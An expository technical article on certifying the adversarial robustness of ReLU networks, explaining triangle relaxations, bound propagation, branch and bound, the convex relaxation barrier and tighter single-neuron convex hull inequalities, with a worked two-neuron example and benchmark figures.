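# Adding linear constraints to convex relaxations of ReLU networks: tighter robustness certificates and what they cost

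## What is a robustness certificate, and why does it need a relaxation?

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy with changes no person would notice. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example. They look for such copies with attacks, which are programs that search for a small change to an image that flips its label. A failed attack doesn't prove that an image has no adversarial examples, because a better search might have found one. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that defences which looked strong when published have often been defeated later by a new class of attacks.

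A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to a particular input within a stated limit alters the network's decision. Exact proofs take a lot of computation, so most methods instead analyze a relaxation, a simpler model that allows every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. If no output of the relaxation changes the decision, no output of the network does either. If some output of the relaxation does change the decision, the result is inconclusive, because the network may not be able to produce that output. Adding linear inequalities can rule out some of the extra outputs, but it increases computing time.

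### The network, the allowed inputs and the margin

A ReLU network works in layers. Each layer multiplies the values from the layer before by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and passes every resulting number z through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns y = max(0, z). The number z that enters a ReLU is its pre-activation. For an input x and a network of L layers:

y⁽⁰⁾ = x,  z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾y⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾,  y⁽ⁱ⁾ = max(0, z⁽ⁱ⁾),  f(x) = z⁽ᴸ⁾.

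The last layer has no ReLU. It returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision.

The set of allowed inputs is usually an ℓ∞ ball, which is a box containing every x whose coordinates each differ from those of the original input x₀ by at most a radius ε. For an image with colour values from 0 to 255, a radius of 2/255 lets every value in every pixel change by up to two steps at once. The reachable set of a layer, or of the output, is the set of all values it takes as x ranges over the box.

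If t is the correct class and j a rival, the margin is f_t(x) − f_j(x). The network is robust at x₀ when the smallest margin over the box is positive for every rival, so ten classes require nine minimisation problems. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) follows the standard practice of appending the subtraction to the network as one more linear layer. The network then has a single output, the margin, and certification means finding a lower bound on that output that is not negative.

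### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and two neurons:

y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2),  y2 = ReLU(x1 − x2).

Suppose the correct class always scores 2.5 and the rival scores y1 + y2. The margin is then 2.5 − y1 − y2, and the network is robust on this box if y1 + y2 stays below 2.5.

It never does. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the sum is

y1 + y2 = x1 + (|x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|)/2 = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|).

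Both terms on the right are at most 1, so the maximum is 2, and the network reaches it at every point with x1 = 1. The worst margin is 0.5. Subtracting x1 from both sides shows that y1 + y2 − x1 equals max(|x1|, |x2|), so its true maximum is 1.

### Why nobody computes the exact answer for large networks

A formula solved the example, but a general method has to go through cases. A ReLU is active when its pre-activation z is positive, so y = z, and inactive when z is negative, so y = 0. Once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is a linear function, and a linear program (the maximisation of a linear function subject to linear inequalities) finds the worst margin among the inputs that produce those states. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ combinations of states, which *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives as the worst-case number of linear subproblems.

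A cleverer method probably can't avoid the explosion in general. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced an early exact solver and is the usual source for the claim that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a huge family of problems for which researchers have found none in decades. The original proof had gaps. For instance, it guessed an input that breaks the property without showing that such an input can always be short enough to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof by instead guessing whether each ReLU is active or inactive and solving a linear program for the rest. It also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

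Even approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time relaxation can guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network. The same paper shows that enumerating a network's linear pieces is close to the best possible method in the worst case under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long the hardest logic puzzles take to solve. The headline result of *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) suggests that the hard cases do not depend on delicately chosen weights.

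These are worst-case results, but the problem is often easier in practice. In Sälzer and Lange's argument, the difficulty comes from the ReLUs whose state is not fixed, and the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. Over a small box of allowed inputs, many neurons never change state. If l and u are lower and upper bounds on a neuron's pre-activation over the box, the neuron is always active when l ≥ 0 and always inactive when u ≤ 0. Only unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, need special treatment. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture, each with 4,804 ReLUs, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the network trained to be easy to certify, an average of 121 ReLUs could be unstable, and an image took 3.5 seconds to verify. In the network trained against attacks, an average of 546 could be unstable, and an image took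 136 seconds.

### The exact encoding

Tjeng and colleagues hand the problem to a solver for mixed-integer programs (MIPs), which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable a that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, along with four inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting a = 0 turns y ≤ u·a into y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. Setting a = 1 turns the last inequality into y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y = z. The encoding therefore allows exactly the values the ReLU can produce.

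This is a "big-M" formulation, named after the large constants that switch a constraint on or off, and *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) calls it the most widely used for ReLUs. The constants should be as small as possible. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with a single symmetric constant, the larger of −l and u, the mean time per image on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 seconds to about 4,600 seconds. Good bounds on the pre-activations matter just as much for the relaxations that follow, because l and u are the only information about the rest of the network that a relaxation of a single ReLU uses.

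### The triangle relaxation

Now let a take any value between 0 and 1. The inequality y ≤ u·a demands a ≥ y/u, while y ≤ z − l(1 − a) demands a ≤ 1 + (y − z)/l. Some a satisfies both exactly when y/u ≤ 1 + (y − z)/l. Multiply by −u·l, which is positive, collect the terms in y, and the variable a is gone:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The same three inequalities follow from the graph of the ReLU. Between l and u, the graph is a flat segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with those three corners. Its upper edge is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which gives the inequality on the right. This relaxation is called the triangle relaxation because of its shape, though many papers call it the Planet relaxation. It is loosest at z = 0, where the ReLU returns 0 and the triangle allows anything from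 0 to −u·l/(u − l).

Replacing each unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation and keeping the stable ones exact turns the minimisation of the margin into a linear program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. Every true computation of the network satisfies the program's constraints, so the program's minimum cannot exceed the true worst margin, and a positive minimum is a certificate. The method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false claim, but it is incomplete because it cannot decide every case, however long it runs. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) explains that the convex set around the network's outputs can reach into the unsafe region even when the true reachable set lies wholly outside it, in which case the method fails to certify a robust network.

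That is what happens in the example. Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2], so l = −2, u = 2, and the upper edge of each triangle is y ≤ 1 + z/2. Adding the two gives

y1 + y2 ≤ 2 + (x1 + x2 + x1 − x2)/2 = 2 + x1 ≤ 3.

The relaxed maximum of y1 + y2 is 3, attained for instance at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where both pre-activations are 1 and the triangles allow y1 = y2 = 1.5. The network itself returns y1 = y2 = 1 there. For y1 + y2 − x1, the terms in x1 cancel and the relaxed maximum is 2. The true maxima are 2 and 1, so the relaxation gap, the difference between the relaxed bound and the true extreme, is 1 in both cases. If the threshold for y1 + y2 is 2.5, the true margin is +0.5 but the relaxed margin is −0.5, so the relaxation fails to certify a network that is robust.

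Each triangle is already the tightest convex description of its own neuron given l and u. The excess arises because no constraint involves both neurons. At x1 = 1 the pre-activations always sum to 2, and y1 and y2 cannot both exceed their true values, but the triangles allow it. The missing constraint is y1 + y2 ≤ 2. This inequality is a cut because every true computation satisfies it and the point with y1 = y2 = 1.5 violates it. In general, a cut has the form c·v ≤ d, where v collects the network's variables, the coefficient vector c is the cut's direction, and the number d is its offset. Here c is (1, 1) on the pair (y1, y2), and d is 2. This cut is also a multi-neuron constraint because it involves more than one ReLU.

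### Bound propagation

Linear programs are slow to solve at the scale of machine learning, where one network may have hundreds of thousands of ReLUs and a test set ten thousand images. Bound propagation needs no solver but gives a somewhat weaker bound. It starts at the output, where the margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's values y, and replaces each y with a line in its pre-activation z. An active neuron's y becomes z, and an inactive neuron's becomes 0. For an unstable neuron, the line depends on the sign of y's coefficient, since the aim is a lower bound on the margin. If the coefficient is negative, a larger y lowers the margin, so the method substitutes the triangle's upper edge. If it is positive, the method substitutes a line from below, αz, with any slope α from 0 to 1. Substituting z = Wy + b then gives a linear function of the previous layer's values, and the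 procedure repeats until only the inputs remain. Over the box, a linear function a·x + c has the minimum a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. In the example, one pass turns 2.5 − y1 − y2 into 0.5 − x1, whose minimum is −0.5, the same bound the linear program gives.

The bound is valid for every choice of slopes, and finding good slopes is a separate optimisation problem. No choice gives a tighter bound than the linear program built from the same l and u. Bound propagation is faster than solving that program, because each step is a matrix operation that suits a graphics processor (GPU). Zhang and colleagues report a speed-up of two to three orders of magnitude over an off-the-shelf solver. Bound propagation also supplies l and u, by treating each pre-activation as if it were the output. Interval arithmetic can supply them with even less computation,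 by adding up the worst case of every term separately. Tjeng and colleagues note that it is exact for the first layer's pre-activations, because the inputs vary independently. Its bounds loosen quickly in deeper layers. In the example it gives y1 ≤ 2 and y2 ≤ 2, so the sum is at most 4.

### Branch and bound

When the relaxed bound fails to prove the property, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one. The usual split fixes an unstable ReLU as active in one case and inactive in the other, which replaces its triangle with an exact line. The property holds if it holds in every case.

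In the example, the bound of 3 is above the threshold of 2.5, so we split on the first neuron. If it is inactive, y1 = 0 and the relaxed maximum falls to 2, which is below the threshold. If it is active, y1 = x1 + x2, and the triangle of the second neuron still allows y2 = 1 at x1 = x2 = 1, where the true value is 0. The bound in this case is still 3, and trees grow because a split can leave the bound unchanged like this. Splitting the active case on the second neuron gives y1 + y2 = 2x1 when both neurons are active and y1 + y2 = x1 + x2 when only the first is. Both are at most 2, so the proof is complete after five bound computations.

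Branch and bound is complete, since after enough splits no unstable neuron remains and every bound is exact, but the number of cases can double with each neuron split. A verifier can also split the input set. Anderson and colleagues prove that a suitable finite partition of this set removes the linear program's error, but that computing the best split into even two parts is NP-hard.

The dominant approach today combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools again used this combination and ran on GPUs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, proved 544. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of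 splitting, because α,β-CROWN also has years of other engineering in it, including cuts.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Papers usually summarise a network's robustness over a whole test set. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a given attack fails to break. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. If the verifier is sound, the share that is truly robust lies between the two, because an input that the attack breaks is not robust and every input that the verifier certifies is robust.

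The gap between the two numbers therefore includes both adversarial examples that the attack missed and robust inputs that the verifier could not prove robust. Only an exact method can separate them. Tjeng and colleagues used one on a small MNIST network at ε = 0.3. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's error and pulls it back into the box. Accuracy under PGD was 77.3%, the best earlier certified accuracy was 65.0%, and the exact figure was 74.2%. So of the 12.3 points between attack and certificate, about 3 were adversarial examples that PGD had missed and about 9 were robust images that had not been proved robust. The relaxation accounted for most of the gap on this network, though the figures are old and the network was small enough to solve completely.

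A verifier with a bug would also narrow the distance, by "proving" that inputs are robust when they are not, and people might not notice on ordinary test images. The 2026 competition therefore included SoundnessBench, a set of problems with planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. Rounding is a subtler worry, because many verification algorithms are based on real arithmetic, whereas computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues caution that whether an input very close to the decision boundary counts as a counterexample may depend on numerical details of the software.

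Recent networks are too large for the exact figure to be computed, even with certified training, which computes the training loss from relaxed bounds. Ladner and colleagues list results for two networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at a radius of 2/255. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image. The standard network classified 83.54% of images correctly. The verifier proved 66.04% of all images robust and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the true robust share is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the same network, it proved 60.28% robust and left 14.33% undecided, which gives a range from 60.3% to 74.6%. The wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it may be the more robust of the two because the ranges overlap.

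## How much does relaxing each neuron separately lose?

A verifier built on the triangle relaxation can fail to certify a robust image for two reasons. It may solve the relaxed problem only approximately, as bound propagation does, or it may solve it exactly and still get a negative margin because the relaxation is too loose. A better solver can fix only the first problem. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) separated the two causes by solving the relaxed problem exactly, which took a great deal of computation. On most of the networks tested, more than half of the certification gap remained.

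### The best relaxation of a single layer

Salman and colleagues describe a family of relaxations that keeps every linear equation z = Wy + b and replaces each step y = ReLU(z) with two inequalities, g(z) ≤ y ≤ h(z). The function g must be convex, h must be concave, and y = ReLU(z) must satisfy both inequalities for every z between the neuron's bounds l and u.

Many methods published under different names belong to this family. Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify use one line above the ReLU and a parallel line below it. CROWN and DeepPoly let the lower line have a different slope. Interval arithmetic also belongs to the family, but it is looser than these methods.

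The tightest member uses the largest convex g and the smallest concave h, which for a ReLU are the edges of the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues call this the optimal layerwise relaxation. It is optimal for a single layer when all we know about the layer's pre-activations is that each lies between its own l and u. The smallest convex set containing every possible combination of the layer's pre-activations and outputs is then one triangle per neuron, with no constraints linking them. The smallest convex set containing every combination the whole network can produce is usually smaller, and minimising the margin over that set would give the exact answer.

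### Why a better solver does not help

For given l and u, no method in the family gives a tighter bound than the linear program, because each minimises over the triangles or a larger set.

A dual method stops enforcing the network's equations and instead adds each equation's violation, times a multiplier, to the margin. Any choice of multipliers gives a sound lower bound, and the method searches for the ones that give the highest bound. This works even with the exact ReLU, so the dual seems to need neither the triangles nor any other relaxation.

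For fixed Lagrange multipliers μ and λ, the problem splits into a separate problem for each neuron, which is to minimise μz − λy over the points (z, y) on the ReLU's graph. This function is linear, so its minimum over the triangle occurs at a corner. All three corners lie on the graph, so the minimum over the graph is the same. Salman and colleagues prove that the best dual bound equals the triangle bound, and they call this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier.

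### Solving the program for every neuron

The limit still depends on l and u, since tighter bounds make smaller triangles. To reach it, Salman and colleagues computed l and u for every neuron by solving linear programs, layer by layer, and then solved one more program for each rival class. This took around 100 million jobs and more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes, which is too much computation for a practical verifier. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier comparison in which the linear programs were 34 to 1,523 times slower than Fast-Lin.

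The networks were small even for 2019, and current verifiers combine relaxations with splitting and cuts, but the results still show clearly how much the triangles alone lose. The table gives percentages of MNIST test images, converted from the error rates that Salman and colleagues report. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The "fast bound" is a dual method equivalent to Fast-Lin, and the MIP solver had an hour for each problem.

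| Training | Hidden neurons | Radius | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by MIP | Certified by linear programs | Certified by fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 × 100 | 0.02 | 89.9 | 86.5 | 73.6 | 64.9 |
| Ordinary | 2 × 100 | 0.03 | 79.6 | 51.3 | 34.3 | 24.2 |
| Against attacks | 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 84.1 | 65.6 | 38.4 | 28.7 |
| Against attacks | 1 × 500 | 0.1 | 88.5 | 69.2 | 39.9 | 32.5 |
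| On relaxed bounds | 2 × 100 | 0.1 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 82.8 | 81.7 |
| On relaxed bounds | 2 × 100 | 0.3 | 42.7 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 33.2 |

In the first four rows, solving the programs exactly certifies 7 to 10 percentage points more than the fast bound. This closes only a fifth to two-fifths of the gap between the fast bound and what the MIP solver proved. The MIP solver ran out of time on some images, so the true share of robust images may be even higher.

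The network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons gives the clearest evidence, because its first-layer bounds are exact and no error can build up from earlier layers. The share of images that the linear programs certify is still at least 29 percentage points below the share that are robust, and this whole gap comes from relaxing the neurons separately.

The triangle relaxation loses much less on networks trained on relaxed bounds. The MIP solver finished on all of these networks, so its figures are exact, and the triangle relaxation loses 2.8 points at radius 0.1 and 0.3 points at radius 0.3. The barrier therefore depends on the network as well as the method. The network at radius 0.3 also misclassifies 39% of unaltered images, so its ease of certification came with a large loss of accuracy.

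In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues measured the largest radius each method could certify on ten MNIST images and ten CIFAR-10 images, and compared it with the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example. On MNIST, the median shortfall of the linear programs ranged from 33% to 79% for networks with ordinary or attack-based training, and from 18% to 31% for those trained with relaxed bounds. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 25% to 52% across all kinds of training. Some of this shortfall may be due to PGD missing closer adversarial examples.

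### What goes wrong in the two-neuron example

In the two-neuron network, the separate bounds put z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 each between −2 and 2, so the pair (z1, z2) lies in a square. But z1 and z2 can't vary independently, and the pairs the network can produce form the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which has half the square's area.

The triangles belong to the square. The impossible outputs y1 = y2 = 1.5 that they allow at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 are a weighted average of what the two ReLUs would do at two corners of the square:

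- at z = (2, 2), with weight 3/4, the outputs are (2, 2);
- at z = (−2, −2), with weight 1/4, the outputs are (0, 0).

The two corner cases average to a pre-activation of (1, 1) and an output of (1.5, 1.5), and any convex set that contains both corners must also contain this average. But neither corner is possible, since z = (2, 2) would require x1 = 2.

The linear program includes the equations for z1 and z2, so it excludes pre-activations outside the diamond, but the excess remains because the triangles were drawn for the whole square. If we build the smallest convex set over the diamond, the excess at this input disappears. The point (1, 1) lies on the diamond's edge from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so any average of points in the diamond that equals (1, 1) uses only points on that edge, where y1 + y2 is always 2.

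Any linear constraint that follows from the separate bounds alone already follows from the triangles. A constraint on two neurons therefore tightens the relaxation only if deriving it requires some fact about how their pre-activations vary together. For example, the cut y1 + y2 ≤ 2 doesn't follow from the separate bounds, because the sum reaches 4 at z = (2, 2) on the square.

To check whether a relaxation has lost anything on a given problem, Zhu and colleagues suggest running the real network on the input where the relaxed problem reaches its optimum. If the network produces the same values as the relaxation, the bound is exact. In the example, the values differ. They also construct a network on which even Fast-Lin is exact for many inputs despite unstable neurons, so the number of unstable neurons is only a rough guide to the loss.

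### How errors reach the next layer

If we add a third neuron to the example, with pre-activation z3 = y1 + y2 − 1, the true range of z3 is [−1, 1]. The linear program with triangles on the first two neurons gives an upper bound of 2, and interval arithmetic gives 3. A triangle with bounds l and u has area −l·u/2, so the third neuron's triangle has area 0.5 with the true bounds, 1 with the linear program's bounds and 1.5 with interval bounds.

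A loose bound can also make the verifier use a triangle relaxation for a neuron that doesn't need one. If the third neuron has z3 = y1 + y2 − 2.5, the true maximum of z3 is −0.5, so the neuron is always inactive. But the relaxed maximum is +0.5, so the verifier must treat the neuron as unstable and allow positive outputs that it never produces.

Salman and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On an attack-trained network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons, solving only the final program exactly raised the average certified radius by 6% over the fast bound. Solving the programs for every neuron raised it by 37%, so most of the gain came from better l and u. The resulting average was still only 0.029, while PGD needed 0.129 to break the network. The shortfall also seems to grow with depth. For attack-trained networks with 100 neurons per layer, the median shortfall was 33% with two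 hidden layers and 64% with nine, but these networks were trained separately and tested on ten images.

### Radius, width and depth

For a neuron in the first layer, we can work out the effect of the radius directly. Let w be its weights and z₀ its pre-activation at the original input. Over the box, the pre-activation ranges from z₀ − r to z₀ + r, where r = ε‖w‖₁. The triangle's height at z = 0 is then

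(r² − z₀²)/(2r) when |z₀| < r, and 0 otherwise.

A larger radius makes more neurons unstable and each triangle taller. Width matters because it affects ‖w‖₁. If a neuron has n equal weights with a fixed sum of squares, ‖w‖₁ grows as √n, so going from 100 inputs to 400 has the same effect on r as doubling the radius.

*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) limits how much these errors can add up to at the output. Tang calls the work preliminary. It studies Fast-Lin's relaxation, a parallelogram with the same upper edge as the triangle and a parallel lower edge through the origin. Tang proves that the total error is at most the sum of the parallelograms' heights, each multiplied by the absolute weight with which it reaches the output. This limit also holds for the triangle relaxation with the same l and u, because each triangle lies inside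 its parallelogram.

Tang also proves a lower limit on the average error for one hidden neuron without a bias, when the original input is drawn from a standard normal distribution. With k = ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w, the expected error is at least

(Φ(k) − 1/2) · ‖w‖₂ · (k − 1/k),

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The formula is informative only when k exceeds 1. For large k, it grows in proportion to the radius, and for weights of a given length it is larger when they are spread over many inputs.

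The result on depth assumes d neurons in every layer, no biases, interval bounds, and the same positive weight everywhere. Under these assumptions, only the first layer introduces error, because every later pre-activation is non-negative and those ReLUs are stable. Each further layer multiplies the error by d times the weight, so the error grows exponentially with depth if this product is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if it is below 1. With 100 neurons per layer, the error doubles at each layer if the weights are 0.02 and halves if they are 0.005.

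These growth results apply to the parallelogram relaxation, not the triangle. The parallelogram allows negative outputs, which cause the error in Tang's examples. The triangle relaxation gives the exact minimum on the single neuron and on the positive-weight networks because it includes y ≥ 0. Under both relaxations, later weights magnify or shrink an error made earlier. The evidence here that the triangle relaxation's error grows with depth comes from the few networks that Salman and colleagues measured.

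Tang also shows that, counterintuitively, carrying linear bounds all the way back to the input gives an arbitrarily worse bound for some networks than stopping at a box around an intermediate layer. A verifier can avoid this loss by computing both bounds and keeping the tighter one.

### The assumption behind the barrier

The barrier holds for relaxations in which each ReLU's constraints involve only its output y and its input z, and assume only that l ≤ z ≤ u. Methods that drop this restriction can get past the barrier. Salman and colleagues mention semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that takes more computation but can account for interactions within a layer, though its bounds are sometimes looser than the triangle's. Constraints on several neurons at once can also get past the barrier, although they have a limit of their own.

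A relaxation can pass the convex relaxation barrier with constraints that each describe a single neuron. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) does this by eliminating z and relating y directly to all the neuron's inputs.

The first neuron of the example shows why this can help. The inputs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) both give z1 = 1, so the triangle allows y1 = 1.5 at both. No convex relaxation can exclude that value at (0.5, 0.5), because it is the weighted average of y1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with weights 3/4 and 1/4. A convex relaxation can exclude it at (1, 0), because any inputs in the box that average to (1, 0) must all have x1 = 1, where y1 = 1 + x2, so their outputs average to exactly 1. But a constraint that involves only z1 and y1 cannot exclude y1 = 1.5 at (1, 0) without also excluding it at (0.5, 0.5).

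## What is gained by relaxing one neuron over all its inputs?

In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018), Anderson, Huchette and colleagues derived the tightest relaxation that relates a neuron's output directly to its inputs, as part of an exact MIP encoding. (This is not the Anderson who studied splitting the input set.) Tjandraatmadja and colleagues then rewrote the relaxation without the 0-or-1 variable, so that fast incomplete verifiers could use it too.

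The relaxation is the convex hull of the neuron over a box, the smallest convex set that contains every point (x, y) with y = ReLU(w·x + b) and x in the box. For a neuron in the first layer, the box is the set of allowed inputs. For a deeper neuron, x holds the previous layer's outputs, and the box is formed by bounding each output separately. This box doesn't capture any dependence between those outputs, so the hull is the tightest convex relaxation only if the verifier uses no information about x beyond the box.

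### The family of inequalities

Suppose each input satisfies L_i ≤ x_i ≤ U_i, and leave out inputs with weight zero. Two quantities per input keep the formulas short:

- s_i = |w_i|(U_i − L_i) is the most that input i can change the pre-activation;
- p_i is the position of x_i in its interval, running from 0 at the end where w_i·x_i is smallest to 1 at the end where it is largest.

If l and u are the bounds that interval arithmetic gives, then z = l + Σ s_i·p_i and u = l + Σ s_i. In this notation, the theorem of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues gives the hull of an unstable neuron as the box, the two lower bounds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and a family of upper bounds:

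y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} s_i·p_i + r·p_h,  where r = u − Σ_{i∈I} s_i.

There is one such inequality for every set of inputs I and every further input h with 0 ≤ r < s_h.

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the positions p_i, where the weights add up to u and the weight on each p_i is at most s_i. The inequality for (I, h) gives each input in I its full weight s_i and gives h the remaining r. The triangle's upper edge is also such a sum, but it uses the same fraction, u/(u − l), of every s_i, so it equals u times the average position, weighted by s_i. The lowest inequality in the family gives the smallest sum that these weights allow. The hull is therefore never looser than the triangle drawn with the same l and u, and its upper bound equals the triangle's when all the positions are equal.

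To see that the inequalities are sound, take a true computation of the neuron. If y = 0, the inequality holds because no term on the right is negative. If y = z, the right-hand side exceeds z by

(s_h − r)(1 − p_h) + Σ s_i(1 − p_i),

where the sum runs over the inputs outside I other than h. Every term is at least zero, because r < s_h and positions never exceed 1.

No tighter convex relaxation of the neuron is possible, for a geometric reason. Starting at the corner of the box where every position is 0, we can switch the inputs to 1 one at a time. The pre-activation rises from l to u along this path and crosses zero at some step. If h is the input switched at that step and I is the set of inputs switched after it, the inequality for (I, h) holds with equality at every corner on the path. Any x in the box is a weighted average of the corners on the path that switches inputs in order of decreasing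 position. The upper bound at x is therefore the same weighted average of the neuron's outputs at those corners, so every convex relaxation must allow it.

At a corner of the input box, the hull allows only the neuron's true output, because a corner is not an average of other points in the box. The triangle can allow outputs far from the true one. Anderson and colleagues consider a neuron that sums an even number n of inputs, each between −1 and 1. If the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the pre-activation is 0 and the neuron returns 0, but the triangle allows any output up to n/2. The hull's upper bound is 0, because one of its constraints limits the output to the sum of xᵢ + 1 over the n/2 inputs set to −1, and each of those terms is 0. The hull's advantage over the triangle can therefore grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

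A neuron can have a huge number of these inequalities because the set of inputs that gives the tightest bound changes with x. With d nonzero weights, the number of pairs (I, h) is at least d and at most ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ items from d. It reaches the maximum when all the s_i are equal and u covers about half of the inputs, since any half may then give the tightest bound. A neuron with 10 inputs can therefore have up to 1,260 inequalities, and one with 100 inputs can have up to about 5 × 10³⁰.

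### Finding the most violated inequality

No verifier could write all of these down, but it doesn't have to. Given a relaxed point, it only needs the inequality that is lowest at that point, and this is the cheapest way to buy u units. The procedure is greedy:

1. Compute the position p_i of every input.
2. Go through the inputs from the lowest position to the highest, adding each to I as long as its s_i fits within what remains of u.
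3. Call the first input that does not fit h, and buy the remaining r units from it.
4. Compare the total with the relaxed value of y. If y is larger, the inequality for (I, h) is the most violated one in the family. If not, the point satisfies all of them.

Sorting n inputs takes time proportional to n log n, but only the cut-off value is needed, and a weighted-median algorithm can find it without a full sort. The algorithm splits the inputs around a trial value, determines which side contains the cut-off, and continues with that side only. The lists shrink fast enough for the total time to be linear in n. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove the linear bound but use the sorting version in their code.

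They also work through a small example by hand, using the neuron y = ReLU(−1.5x1 + x2 + 0.5), with x1 in [0, 3] and x2 in [0, 1.5], and a relaxed point with x1 = 1, x2 = 1.5 and y = 1.5. Here l = −4 and u = 2. The first weight is negative, so position 0 for x1 is at x1 = 3, which gives p1 = 2/3 and s1 = 4.5. For the second input, p2 = 1 and s2 = 1.5. The first input has the smaller p and can supply both units, for a total of 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. Since 1.5 is more than 4/3, the point violates y ≤ 2 − (2/3)x1. The neuron's true output at this input is 0.5, so the new bound removes only part of the excess.

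### The two-neuron example

For y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) on the box [−1, 1]², we have u = 2 and s1 = s2 = 2, so either input alone can supply everything. The positions are (1 + x1)/2 and (1 + x2)/2, and the two inequalities are y1 ≤ 1 + x1 and y1 ≤ 1 + x2. In the second neuron, x2 has a negative weight and its position is (1 − x2)/2. Together:

y1 ≤ min(1 + x1, 1 + x2),  y2 ≤ min(1 + x1, 1 − x2).

Adding y1 ≤ 1 + x2 to y2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2. This bound equals the true maximum, whereas the triangle relaxations gave 3. With the threshold at 2.5, the relaxed margin rises from −0.5 to +0.5, so the verifier can certify the network without splitting. The cut y1 + y2 ≤ 2 involves both neurons, but here it follows from two inequalities that each involve only one.

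For y1 + y2 − x1, the new relaxation does not improve the bound. At x1 = x2 = 0 it allows y1 = 1 and y2 = 1, so the bound is still 2, although the true maximum is 1. Here y1 = 1 is the average of the first neuron's outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and y2 = 1 is the average of the second neuron's outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two averages use different corners, and no single set of weights on the corners produces both values. Since each hull is already the tightest for its neuron over this box, only an inequality that involves both neurons can lower the bound.

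### Two verifiers built on the relaxation

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built one verifier around a linear program and another around bound propagation. Both compute the bounds l and u for every neuron, layer by layer, using the new inequalities at each step.

OptC2V first solves the linear program with triangles. For every neuron in the layers below the one it is bounding, it then adds the inequality that the solution violates most as a cut. With these cuts added, it solves the program again. It does this three times for each bound and then discards the cuts. The triangles stay in the program throughout, which matters because the hull uses interval bounds, and a triangle drawn with tighter values of l and u can exclude points that the hull allows.

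FastC2V avoids the linear program. Bound propagation has room for only one upper line per neuron, so the method has to pick one inequality from the family:

1. It runs an ordinary backward pass with the lines that DeepPoly uses, which gives a bound and the input at which the relaxation attains it.
2. It runs forward from that input, computing each neuron's value from whichever line the backward pass used. The result is a complete relaxed point.
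3. At each unstable neuron, it looks for the most violated inequality at that point and, if there is one, makes it the neuron's new upper line.
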